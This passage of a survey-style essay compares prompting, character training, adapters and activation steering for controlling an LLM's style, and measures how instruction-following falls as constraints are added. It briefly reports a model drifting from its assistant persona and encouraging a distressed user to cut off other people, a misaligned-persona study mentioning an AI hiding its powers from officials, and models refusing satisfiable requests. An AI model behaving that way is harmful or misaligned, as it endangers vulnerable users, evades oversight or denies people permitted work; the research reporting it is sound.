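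The fall is much larger with several constraints, but each one doesn't necessarily fade faster when combined with others. If three constraints each lost 26% of their success rate independently, the joint rate would fall by $1 - 0.74^3$, or about 59%, which is more than the 38% observed. The 63% in the last row also mixes two effects, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. Whatever the cause, even the best model met all three constraints in fewer than 60% of its answers at turn 50. Ten of the eleven models have openly available weights, and the eleventh is a light version of Gemini from March 2026, so today's strongest models may do better.

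Repeating the requirements is a simple remedy that needs no training. When the simulated user replaced an old constraint with a new one, success returned to roughly its first-turn level, though it then fell faster than before. The models could therefore still follow a fresh instruction late in the conversation. Kutomanov describes an earlier test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points on average. A chatbot's software can add such a reminder to every message without the user seeing it.

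Training doesn't fully prevent drift either. The ordinary helpful assistant is itself a trained character, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked it during conversations. Llama 3.3 70B gradually left this character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging the user to cut off other people. In the 2026 book chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert, who also co-wrote *Open Character Training*, takes this as a sign that character training alone may not stop slow drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) looked for drift in long coding sessions with 23 leading models from ten organisations. Some models left their usual manner almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly changed. Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens brought back more of the assistant's usual register in all of them.

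So fading is a weaker argument for training than it first appears, because none of these experiments makes the fair comparison, between a trained style and an instruction that software repeats at every turn. Maiya and colleagues' conversation test ends at the second reply.

### Trained characters outside the chat window

The characters from *Open Character Training* also weaken when the models do something other than chat. In a 2026 experiment with ten of the eleven characters, the same trained models worked as agents, calling tools in a loop until they sent an email. The original classifier identified the character with an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies, depending on the model, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the bodies of the emails. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so some character remained. More of it remained when the models drafted an email without tools, which suggests that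 most of the loss came from the agent set-up and a smaller part from the email format.

Part of this drop may come from the measurement, because the classifier was trained on chat replies and may miss a character that is expressed differently in an email. A sarcastic assistant might also reasonably be less sarcastic in a work email. But the notice about the lift is much closer to that email than to a chat reply, because it is written for other people and a company might well have an agent write and send it. On this evidence, the company can't assume that a style it trained in chat will appear at full strength in the notice.

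A partial reply comes from Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They used newer and larger models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Their character had a single attribute, caution about money and other resources, but it had to be present to an exact degree. They defined the value of an amount of $x$ dollars as $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$. For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the sure payment that is equally good is

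$$-100 \ln\left(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5\right) \approx 38 \text{ dollars}.$$

A model with the right amount of caution therefore takes the coin flip over a certain $37 but prefers a certain $39.

Dhoot and colleagues also changed the training method. The student model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its system prompt, computes the probability it would have given each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. The practice questions asked for open-ended decisions about matters such as personal finance, and none offered a choice between two options with stated odds. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model directly on such choices, some of them on 1,000 worked answers.

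They then tested all the models in unfamiliar formats, including one in which the model had to act through a tool call. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, averaged over four of the formats, while the copies trained on test-style questions did so in 46% to 57%. When the prompt no longer listed the options, those copies often kept to their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble. But on the Gemma models, the copies trained on test-style questions did as well as the character-trained versions or better. The Qwen figures also somewhat overstate how well character training works, since they come from the best of twelve versions, each trained with a different constitution.

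These results complicate the argument from examples, because a model can learn the layout of its examples along with the quality they illustrate, and then fail when the layout changes. If every training notice is about a lift, the model may write well about lifts and little else. Constitutions that described what the model is like worked better than ones that gave it procedures, and adding worked examples to a constitution usually made the result worse.

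A trained student can sometimes apply a trait more reliably than the prompted model that taught it. Dhoot and colleagues treat the prompted model as an upper limit, but in the unfamiliar formats their best Qwen students beat the prompted copies that had taught them. The exact degree of a trait was harder to teach. The largest Gemma student learned to be cautious, but it was too cautious in every test case close to the point where the two choices are equally good.

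### What else changes

Training a model on one character can change traits other than the intended ones. Maiya and colleagues gave their models pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and recorded which one each model expressed. The average correlation between three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. A constitution of about ten statements had moved the three models towards much the same profile, including on traits it never mentions. This is useful for getting the whole profile but a problem when only one attribute should change.

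*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, measured these shifts on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each of the eleven trained versions answered moral dilemmas, and models then judged which of two answers better fitted a given constitution. The method, from *EigenBench* (2025), gives more weight to judges that other models rate highly and converts the results into chess-style Elo scores. On this scale, a gain of 156 points means a model's share of the judges' trust is about two and a half times as large as before.

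That was the average gain on the character that a model had trained on, so the training generally worked. The other scores are less reassuring:

- Training on any of the other ten characters lowered the score for goodness, the researchers' name for the flourishing character. Even the loving character had this effect.
- The sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model that had trained on it.

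The link between sarcasm and misalignment may arise partly because the judges misread irony. In one published example, the sarcastic model plainly mocks the idea that an AI system should hide its powers from city officials by pretending to agree with it, which a judge could mistake for approval. Some of the judges were themselves misaligned models, and the researchers doubt that such models judge reliably. The comparison also used trained models from the end of the preference stage, before they had learned from their own self-descriptions.

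Prompting also had side effects, which the researchers describe as somewhat stronger overall, but they followed a different pattern. A prompt for sarcasm did not make the model look misaligned, and several prompts for other characters raised its goodness score. Prompting was also less reliable at producing the intended trait. The mathematical character gained 223 points from training but lost 26 when it was only in the prompt. Because both methods have side effects, a company has to check the attributes it wants to leave unchanged whichever it uses.

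A further experiment gave models trained on one character a prompt for another. Of the variation explained by training or the prompt, training accounted for 78.5% and the prompt for 21.5%, averaged over the loving, sarcastic and misaligned constitutions. Hardly any prompt could change how loving a model was, but a loving prompt undid most of the effect of misaligned and sarcastic training. How much control a user keeps after training therefore depends on the trait. In this experiment, the traits closest to the model's original training were the hardest to override. The case for combining controls inside the model covers the separate problem of adding several trained adapters together.

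Dhoot and colleagues found that training for caution had another side effect in all four newer models, increasing their preference for short-term reward, which the models' constitutions did not ask for. Scores on general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed this change.

### How laboratories combine training and instructions

The leading developers use both methods. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) presented character training as a way to give Claude models traits that go beyond avoiding harm. Amanda Askell, who worked on those traits at Anthropic, described the process in an interview that Lambert quotes. The model writes questions about a chosen trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait.

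Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) now sets out the intended character at much greater length. Anthropic says that it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training conversations and rank possible answers. The company also gives the model more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and says that any other training or instruction should be consistent with the constitution. Formatting instructions can still go into a system prompt. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes an instruction from Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt to leave out bullet points and bold type if the user asks.

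OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, separates hard rules from defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users and developers can't override the hard rules, but defaults apply only until someone asks for something else. Tone, level of detail, format and point of view are all defaults. The model may adjust its tone or style to suit the context without being asked, but it needs a clear instruction to depart from truthfulness or objectivity. Under this scheme, the manager can set all four attributes of the lift notice in the prompt. Training sets the defaults the model uses when the manager hasn't specified these attributes, and it must also teach the model to depart from those defaults on request.

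Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI adds that instruction-following, personality and safety limits often need different training techniques, and that no training can cover every situation. It also says that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. Lambert says the hardest part is getting reliable behaviour in "a long tail of niche situations". Writing a formal, slightly funny notice in the voice of a broken lift is one of those situations.

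## The case for combining controls inside the model

No developer can collect training examples for every niche situation. Supporters of the third position would instead build one control per attribute and switch on the ones each request needs. Formal text and funny text are both plentiful, so a company could build a control from each and produce a formal, funny notice without having any examples of such notices. *PERSONA* (2026) applies this idea to the Big Five personality traits, with a library of directions in a model's activations for the high and low ends of each trait.

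Each control would also have a numerical setting. If the notice about the lift is too funny, the company could turn humour down from 1 to 0.5 and leave the other controls unchanged. All of this depends on each control having the same effect when combined with others as it has alone.

### Adding directions and adding weight changes

Let $h$ be the activations at one layer of a model for one token. The direction $v_k$ for attribute $k$ is usually the average activations with the attribute minus those without it. To control $K$ attributes, researchers add a weighted sum of the directions:

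$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k v_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of attribute $k$.

Adapter arithmetic does the same with weights. If $W_0$ is one of the model's original weight matrices and $\Delta W_k$ is the change that training on attribute $k$ made to it, the combined model uses

$$W' = W_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\, \Delta W_k.$$

Setting $s_k$ to 0.5 applies half the change, and setting it to −1 reverses the change. *Personality Vector* (2025) obtains each $\Delta W_k$ by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights. A LoRA adapter stores the change directly, as the product of two thin matrices.

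Adapters and activation steering are similar because both add a vector to a layer's output. An adapter adds $\Delta W_k x$, where $x$ is the layer's input. In the smallest possible adapter, $\Delta W_k = b a^\top$, so it adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$, a fixed direction $b$ with a strength that depends on the text so far. Plain activation steering also adds a fixed direction, but uses the same strength throughout.

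When two directions overlap, adding them makes each setting change both attributes. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 whose cosine is $c$. Adding $\alpha u + \beta v$ moves the activations by $\alpha + \beta c$ along $u$ and by $\beta + \alpha c$ along $v$. If the directions are orthogonal, $c$ is 0 and each attribute gets the amount its own setting specifies. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" at a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding one unit of each direction therefore moves the activations 0.55 units along each direction in the first pair and 1.46 units in the second.

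An engineer who knows the cosine can correct for it by adding $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$ units of each direction to get a full unit along both "concise" and "expert". But the combined push is then about 1.9 units long, compared with 1.4 for two orthogonal directions, and large pushes tend to make the text incoherent. Each new attribute also changes the calculation. Directions also differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 among the personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues measured, so the longest can outweigh the others unless the engineer rescales them.

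Formality and humour could easily be an opposed pair. In the model answers that *APM* analysed, "formal" and "dry" were at the opposite end of an axis from "colloquial". If activations have a similar structure, making the notice funnier would also make it less formal. Attributes that seldom occur together are probably more likely than others to have opposed directions, so simple addition would work worst on the rare combinations it is meant to produce.

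### Ten adapters for five traits

*Persona Cartography* (2026) is the fullest test of adapter arithmetic on character. The researchers used a modified Open Character Training recipe to make ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the Big Five traits. Each constitution described a model that was high or low in one trait and did not vary on the other four. The teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers, whereas the original recipe used the student's answers as the rejected ones. They found that this change reduced the correlations between traits.

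They trained adapters for six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, but ran the full set of tests only on Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored each trait in the text on a scale from −4 to 4.

All ten adapters changed their own trait more than any other, and larger scales mostly produced larger changes. Multiplying an adapter by −1 also reversed its effect. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration when it can't solve a problem. On a set of impossible problems, the reversed neuroticism amplifier had about the same effect as the adapter trained to suppress neuroticism.

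To test whether the adapters' effects add, the researchers combined the conscientiousness suppressor with the extraversion amplifier on Llama. The conscientiousness score was close to what the suppressor produced alone, and the extraversion score was close to what the amplifier produced alone. The researchers could also set openness and neuroticism fairly independently when they varied both over a range of scales. The traits that neither adapter targeted were harder to predict, so a company that wants them unchanged would still have to measure them for each combination.

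In one case, a second adapter mostly removed a side effect of the first. With the agreeableness amplifier, Llama complied with fewer harmful requests disguised to get past its training, but it also refused more harmless ones. When the conscientiousness amplifier was added, Llama still complied with fewer of the harmful requests and refused few extra harmless ones, a combination that no single adapter achieved.

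Strong settings reduce a model's ability. The researchers gave Llama five adapters at once, one for each trait, set their scales at random, and tested the model's general knowledge. Scores mostly held up when the scales added up to about 2 or less, and a loss was much more likely above that. At that limit, five equally strong traits would get 0.4 each, less than half the strength at which each adapter was trained. Larger models lost less as the scales increased, so the limit may be higher for current models.

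One clear advantage of the adapters over a prompt is that their effect lasts. In 15-turn conversations, a system prompt lowered Llama's openness score at first, but the score drifted back to its usual level. It stayed down with the adapter and with activation capping, which stops the activations from moving beyond a set point along a chosen direction. The researchers did not match the strengths of the three methods, so the results show which effects were steadier but not which method lowers openness more. They also did not remind the model of the system prompt during the conversations.

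#### A change that all the adapters share

The researchers also trained a control adapter with a constitution written to keep the model from varying on any of the five traits, so it should have changed very little. But on one test, which measured how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly corrected it, the control had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness amplifier.

This matters for addition. If every adapter consists of a shared change $m$ and a change $d_k$ specific to its trait, then

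$$\sum_k s_k\, \Delta W_k = \Big(\sum_k s_k\Big)\, m + \sum_k s_k\, d_k.$$

The shared part grows with the sum of the scales even if the traits are independent. That may be one reason knowledge scores fall as the sum rises.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished follow-up to *Persona Cartography*, looked for such a shared part in 134 adapters for Qwen3.5 4B, each trained on one adjective. In the adapters from the self-description stage of training, one shared direction accounted for 15% of each adapter's squared size. When this direction was added to the original model, 46% of its answers, up from none, replaced the usual advice with first-person speech such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". A mixture of adapters with equal positive and negative weights cancelled the shared direction and did not have this effect.

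The draft also offers less support for the idea that adapters' effects add up. Its researchers averaged adjective adapters into five dials, one per Big Five trait, and tested ten mixtures of them. They predicted each mixture's effect by adding the effects of its dials. The predictions were off by a median of 53% of the predicted change, about two and a half times what noise in the judge's scores would explain. *Persona Cartography* describes its combinations as approximately additive. Its adapters were trained for whole traits, which may explain some of the difference. The draft covers one small model and 24 test scenarios, so neither result is conclusive.

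### Adding adapters for sentiment and topic

In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) combined adapters for more conventional attributes without further training. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that compresses the main model to save memory. They trained three adapters for sentiment (on Yelp reviews, IMDb film reviews and single sentences from reviews) and two for topic. The main models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

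They compared adding the adapters' outputs, averaging the outputs, and averaging the adapters' weights. Adding the outputs is adapter arithmetic with every $s_k$ set to 1, because $\sum_k \Delta W_k x = (\sum_k \Delta W_k)\,x$. Averaging the outputs of $N$ adapters sets every $s_k$ to $1/N$. The table gives the percentage of texts with the requested sentiment, averaged over six test sets.

| Sentiment adapters | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
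|---|---|---|
| One, trained on Yelp reviews | 85.1 | 86.7 |
| One, trained on a mix of all three datasets | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Three, outputs added | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Three, outputs averaged | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| Three, weights averaged | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Separate adapters added together did better than one adapter trained on all the data, which gives this position some support. But all three adapters control sentiment, so they reinforce one another, and their lead over the best single adapter is less than a point. A formality adapter and a humour adapter might be less compatible. Lorandi and Belz also tested sentiment and topic together, and report that adding the adapters' outputs matched or beat the other ways of combining them in all their tests.

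Averaging adapters trained for different attributes weakens the effect of each one as more are added. With four adapters, the notice would get only a quarter of the trained formality and a quarter of the trained humour.

None of this shows whether the adapters work better than an instruction, because the main models had no instruction training. Without adapters, they got the sentiment right in 58% to 60% of texts. A useful test would compare the adapters with instruction-tuned versions of these models that are simply asked for a positive review.

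### More careful ways to combine directions

Research on activation steering has concentrated on the interference problem. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, cite earlier work that found adding directions for several attributes "largely unsuccessful". Their alternative, K-Steering, replaces the separate directions with one small neural network $g$, trained to tell from a model's activations which of several tones a text has. While the model writes, the method calculates which change to the activations would most increase the network's scores for the wanted tones and decrease them for the unwanted ones:

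$$h' = h - \alpha \nabla_h L, \qquad L = -\operatorname{mean}_{\text{wanted}}\, g(h) + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unwanted}}\, g(h).$$

The direction therefore depends on the current activations and takes all the wanted tones into account together.

Oozeer and colleagues measured success with a second network, which used the model's final layer to estimate the probability of each of six tones. On OLMo 2 7B, steering towards one tone raised its probability by an average of 0.37. The average gain per tone was 0.21 when steering towards two tones and 0.09 for three. Much of this drop comes from the measure. The six probabilities add up to 1, so three wanted tones can't average more than a third each.

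The judge model's scores are a more serious problem. For each model and number of attributes, the researchers took the combination where the second network's scores for K-Steering and plain addition differed most, and had a judge model score the texts. K-Steering got the higher network score every time, but in three of the five cases with three attributes, the judge rated the wanted qualities as stronger after plain addition. The second network has the same design as the one that does the steering, so it may make the same mistakes.

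Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, rotates activations instead of adding to them. It first finds the subspace that the directions for all the wanted attributes span. At each token it checks whether the activations point away from any of those attributes, and if none needs correcting it changes nothing. Otherwise it splits the activations into a part inside the subspace and a part outside, $h = h_{\text{in}} + h_{\perp}$, and computes

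$$h' = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert\, t + h_{\perp},$$

where $t$ is a direction of length 1 that gives most weight to the attributes furthest off target. The rotation doesn't lengthen the activations, so the method can act at every layer without its pushes piling up. An optional extra push helps when an attribute is only faintly present. The method needs no training for a new combination.

Ghasemi and colleagues scored balance with a measure that is positive only if every wanted attribute improves. With three tones at once, plain addition scored −0.13 on Llama 3.2 3B, −0.02 on Qwen 2.5 7B and −0.07 on Llama 3.1 8B, while ORBIT scored +0.02, +0.59 and +0.24. These gains are small on the judge's scale of 0 to 10. In a test of pairs of personality traits, including humour and empathy, ORBIT improved only 57% of the wanted traits on the smallest model, and K-Steering improved 17%.

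### How the controls compare with a plain instruction

The main comparisons in both of those papers leave out prompting. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, included it, along with K-Steering, ORBIT and a method of their own. Theirs keeps a fixed direction for each attribute but lets a trained gate set the strength from the current activations:

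$$\alpha_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

The gate can apply stronger control where the text is losing the attribute and weaker control where the attribute is already present. Builders can train each gate separately on text that shows its attribute and combine the gates later, or train the gates together on text that shows all the attributes at once.

The study covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and Aya families. It tested 126 combinations, each pairing one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, such as formal, funny or serious. As in *AxBench*, the overall score is a harmonic mean, in this case of the scores for language, behaviour and relevance.

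| Method | Average score | Needs text showing both attributes? |
|---|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | Yes |
| Second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 | Yes |
| Prompting | 72.4 | No |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | No |
| Plain addition | 49.6 | No |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | No |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | No |

Every method that needed no examples of the combination lost to the prompt. The separately trained gates had beaten prompting on seven of the nine models when controlling single attributes, but they lost that lead when used in pairs. Each gate had learned to respond to activations that no other control had altered, and a second control changes those activations.

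Training the gates together fixes this and beats the prompt by ten points, a strong result for control inside the model. But joint training requires text that shows both attributes, which removes much of the method's original promise. Such text is scarce for rare combinations, and a company that had it could also use it to train an ordinary adapter. Some combinations may not need their own training text, since Gurgurov and colleagues report that their gates also worked in six languages that were not in the training data. However, every pair included a language, so the experiments didn't test whether gates can combine two conflicting styles, such as formality and humour.

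The gates also reduced general knowledge somewhat. On two Llama models, average accuracy fell from 70.7% without steering to 63.9% with two gates trained together, and to 41.6% when two directions were simply added.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, test plain addition under more favorable conditions by applying each direction at the layer where it works best. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. For a short answer in another language, the combined directions still generally scored below an instruction as simple as "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with a slight overlap at late layers that Kang and colleagues think may explain the uneven results. If so, even a slight overlap can interfere with plain addition.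 Their conciseness score improves with any reduction in length, so it wouldn't show whether steering can keep a notice just under 80 words.

### Which attributes suit steering

Some attributes are much easier to steer than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, one behaviour at a time. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

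| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better for general dispositions but much worse when the model needed specific knowledge or vocabulary. On this evidence, the manager should ask for the lift's point of view in the prompt. Humour might be a better candidate for steering, because it is more like a disposition.

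The steered answers' small lead on personality came with large losses in relevance and coherence. Across all behaviours, they averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, while the prompted answers from Llama and a GPT-4 model averaged about 80. Coherence fell from about 88 with prompting to 49.3 with steering.

Bas and Novak also found that as they increased the strength setting, the behaviour first became more pronounced and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The best strength differed between behaviours, and the distance between the two sets of activations used to derive a direction did not predict how well that direction would work. Being able to adjust the strength smoothly therefore does not guarantee fine-grained control.

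*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on tasks with more practical consequences. One part uses requirements that a program can check, such as writing in lower case, using a single sentence or ending with "Hope this helps!". Researchers extract a direction by comparing activations with and without the written instruction, then test whether the direction alone makes the model comply on new questions. On all three models tested, prompting did better than every steering method reported. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that prompts have their largest advantage on narrow targets, and the notice's word limit is one such target.

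Another part of the benchmark gives a model a set of tools and a user's request. The model has to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no tool fits. On Qwen 3 8B, one steering method made the right decision in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% for prompting. But steering scored 16.25% on whether the model then followed up successfully, while prompting scored 24.5%.

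These results suggest using prompts for some attributes and adapters for others. The manager could put the point of view and the word limit in the prompt, and the company could supply its usual dry tone through an adapter. It is less clear how well a prompt and an adapter work together. In the draft study of 134 adapters, using both for the same trait moved Qwen3.5 4B's activations 18% further in that trait's direction than the prompt alone. The adapter alone moved them 70% as far as the prompt did, so the two effects largely overlapped.

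## How success falls as instructions are added

If the prompt has to specify the point of view, the word limit and perhaps the humour, it matters how soon a model starts to miss requirements as the list grows. Each requirement may have its own chance of failing, so that a longer list gives the model more chances to slip. Or the requirements may interfere with each other, so that a model which reliably keeps a notice under 80 words stops doing so when the notice must also be funny. The manager can predict the result from the model's record on single requirements if failures only accumulate, but that record is misleading if the requirements interfere.

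If overall success falls only because each added constraint is another chance to fail, each constraint's success rate should stay the same however many others accompany it, and failures should be spread randomly across the answers.

### Fifteen models and up to twelve constraints

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested both predictions with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt asks for a short text on a given topic under one to twelve constraints, drawn at random from 36 types. For example, the text might need exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and a particular set of words. Programs check every constraint. Another program rejects contradictory combinations, which removes about a third of the sets of four constraints and 98% of the sets of twelve.

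Averaged over 15 models, the per-constraint success rate with $k$ constraints closely follows

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each added constraint cuts the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve on lists of up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight constraints the models met about 41% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of answers met all eight. Joint success started at 70.7% with one constraint and ended at 1.4% with twelve.

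The models differed greatly in how long a list they could manage:

| Number of constraints at which joint success first falls below 50% | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 235B, Grok 4.1 |
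| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

Twelve of the 15 models have a threshold of three constraints or fewer. Only the best two fit Vasileva's conclusion that reliable performance breaks down beyond five or six constraints for all the models. The threshold also depends on how hard the constraints are. With the easier instructions that Harada and colleagues used, OpenAI's older o3-mini met all ten in 78% of answers when set to reason at length. Because the threshold varies with difficulty, it is hard to conclude much from the resemblance Vasileva notes between five or six constraints and the limits of human working memory.

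The scores probably understate what some of the models can do. Most were limited to 4,096 tokens for their whole output. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with that limit and second with 16,384, and other models that reason before answering may also have run out of tokens, especially on long lists. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable requests were refusals. The checking programs also made mistakes. An audit of an earlier version disputed about 10% of the recorded failures, and Vasileva has since fixed most of the faults. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, so the exact thresholds are already out of date.

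### Which constraints give way first

Constraints on the structure of the text, such as the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, lost about twice as much of their initial success per added constraint as constraints on particular words or letters. The models met an exact paragraph count practically every time when it was the only constraint, but only 40% of the time over all list lengths. Success at avoiding a particular word fell only from 98% to 90%. The requirement that each sentence begin with the last word of the previous one was among the quickest to fail, losing more than half of its initial success once there were four constraints.

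Avoiding a word can take a single choice, but meeting a required count means tracking it to the end, and any late change can spoil it. To test this explanation, Vasileva also gave partial credit, so that a 48-word text with a 50-word target scores 0.96 but still fails. The constraints with the most near misses tended to decline fastest (rank correlation of magnitude 0.58), so the models often seem to interpret the request correctly but fail to carry it out.

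This makes the manager's word limit more likely to be broken than a request to mention the stairs, although "under 80 words" is easier to meet than an exact count. Formality and humour are harder to rank. Vasileva rejected "maintain formal tone throughout" as a candidate because no program can check it.

The benchmark also contains 444 impossible requests, in which two demands contradict each other. Models usually included a required word even when told to avoid one of its letters, and usually left out digits when told both to write numbers as digits and to use no digits. A user who suspects that two requirements conflict should therefore say which takes priority, since the model may strongly favor one of them.

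### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate nearly independently and pairs of constraints hardly interfere. The main evidence is a correlation, $\varphi$, between failing one constraint and failing another in the same answer, where 0 means the two failures are unrelated. Vasileva calculated it separately for each model and list length, then took the median over models for each of 601 pairs. The average was 0.067, and more than half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. An exact sentence count and an acrostic spelled by the first letters of the sentences had a $\varphi$ of 0.50, because the wrong number of sentences breaks both.

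The headline averages do not look independent, though. If they were, the joint success rate would be about 0.08% (0.407⁸), but the measured rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

Some of that gap comes from averaging over unlike models. If one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, the first meets two constraints together 81% of the time and the second 1%, an average of 41%. Squaring their average per-constraint rate of 50% would give only 25%. Raising each of the 15 models' per-constraint rates at eight constraints to the eighth power, then averaging the results, gives a joint rate of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5, with a per-constraint rate of 80%, accounts for three quarters of that.

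Differences in difficulty between constraints don't have the same effect. If one constraint succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, an answer that needs both succeeds 9% of the time, compared with 25% if each succeeded half the time. Mixing easy and hard constraints therefore can't raise joint success above what the average implies unless easy constraints tend to appear together. The compatibility check may group them slightly, since it rejects 82% of the sets of eight.

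The step from 1.5% to 5.7% suggests that failures bunch together in some answers. The thresholds in the table above allow a check on single models, where averaging over models plays no part. Each model's joint success was at least 50% at the last list length before its threshold:

| Model | Constraints | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate if failures were independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
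| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8% | 40% | at least 50% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 80.2% | 33% | at least 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7% | 37% | at least 50% |

Independence is therefore a poor approximation for the three best models. The median over models can hide bunching that occurs in only a few of them. Weak correlations also add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. If every pair had a $\varphi$ of 0.067, a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from answer to answer, would predict joint success of about 0.5%, six times the figure under independence.

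Answers that fail entirely are a likely cause of the bunching. Suppose a model refuses or runs out of space two thirds of the time, and otherwise meets each constraint with 90% probability. Overall, it meets each constraint about 30% of the time, but it meets all eight in 14% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro may fit this pattern. When given eight constraints, it met 30% of them, and it put its answer between the required tags in only 47% of responses.

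DeepSeek V4 Pro looks even more extreme, with per-constraint and joint rates of 22.4% each over the whole benchmark, but some of its answers must have met only some of their constraints. At a fixed list length, the two rates are equal only if every answer meets all of its constraints or none, and DeepSeek's per-constraint rates at the twelve list lengths average about 28%, which is higher than its joint rate. The overall rates can still be equal because the per-constraint rate counts an answer with twelve constraints twelve times, while the joint rate counts it once. For example, if a model meets the only constraint in one answer and one of three in another, both rates are 50%.

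Vasileva attributes the equality to answer extraction. When the tags are missing, the program scores the entire response, including any reasoning, and the response then tends to fail many constraints at once. DeepSeek left out the tags in 27% of responses, which can account for at most about a third of its failed answers. Lack of space also seems to have mattered, since DeepSeek's threshold rose from three constraints to five when only its output allowance was increased.

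The paper's own comparison with independence does not settle the question. The paper reports that, with one constraint, joint success is 26 points higher than independence predicts. But joint and per-constraint success are the same when there is only one constraint, so a correctly matched prediction would show no gap. The prediction evidently used rates averaged over all list lengths, which are too low for short lists.

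Even a $\varphi$ of zero would not show that constraints do not interfere, because $\varphi$ compares answers with the same number of constraints and can't detect an effect that is equal across all constraints. If each added constraint made every other one slightly harder, $\varphi$ could stay at zero while the per-constraint rate fell. That rate did fall, from about 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight, and accumulation alone would not lower it.

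### How much of the loss is accumulation?

Harada and colleagues' results for ten compatible instructions let us separate the two effects. The table's third column of figures shows what joint success would have been if the model had followed each instruction as often as it did when given that instruction alone. The fourth column shows the same calculation using the lower rate the model achieved for each instruction when all ten were present.

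| Model | One instruction | Each of ten | Joint, from the single rate | Joint, from the rate with ten | Joint, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

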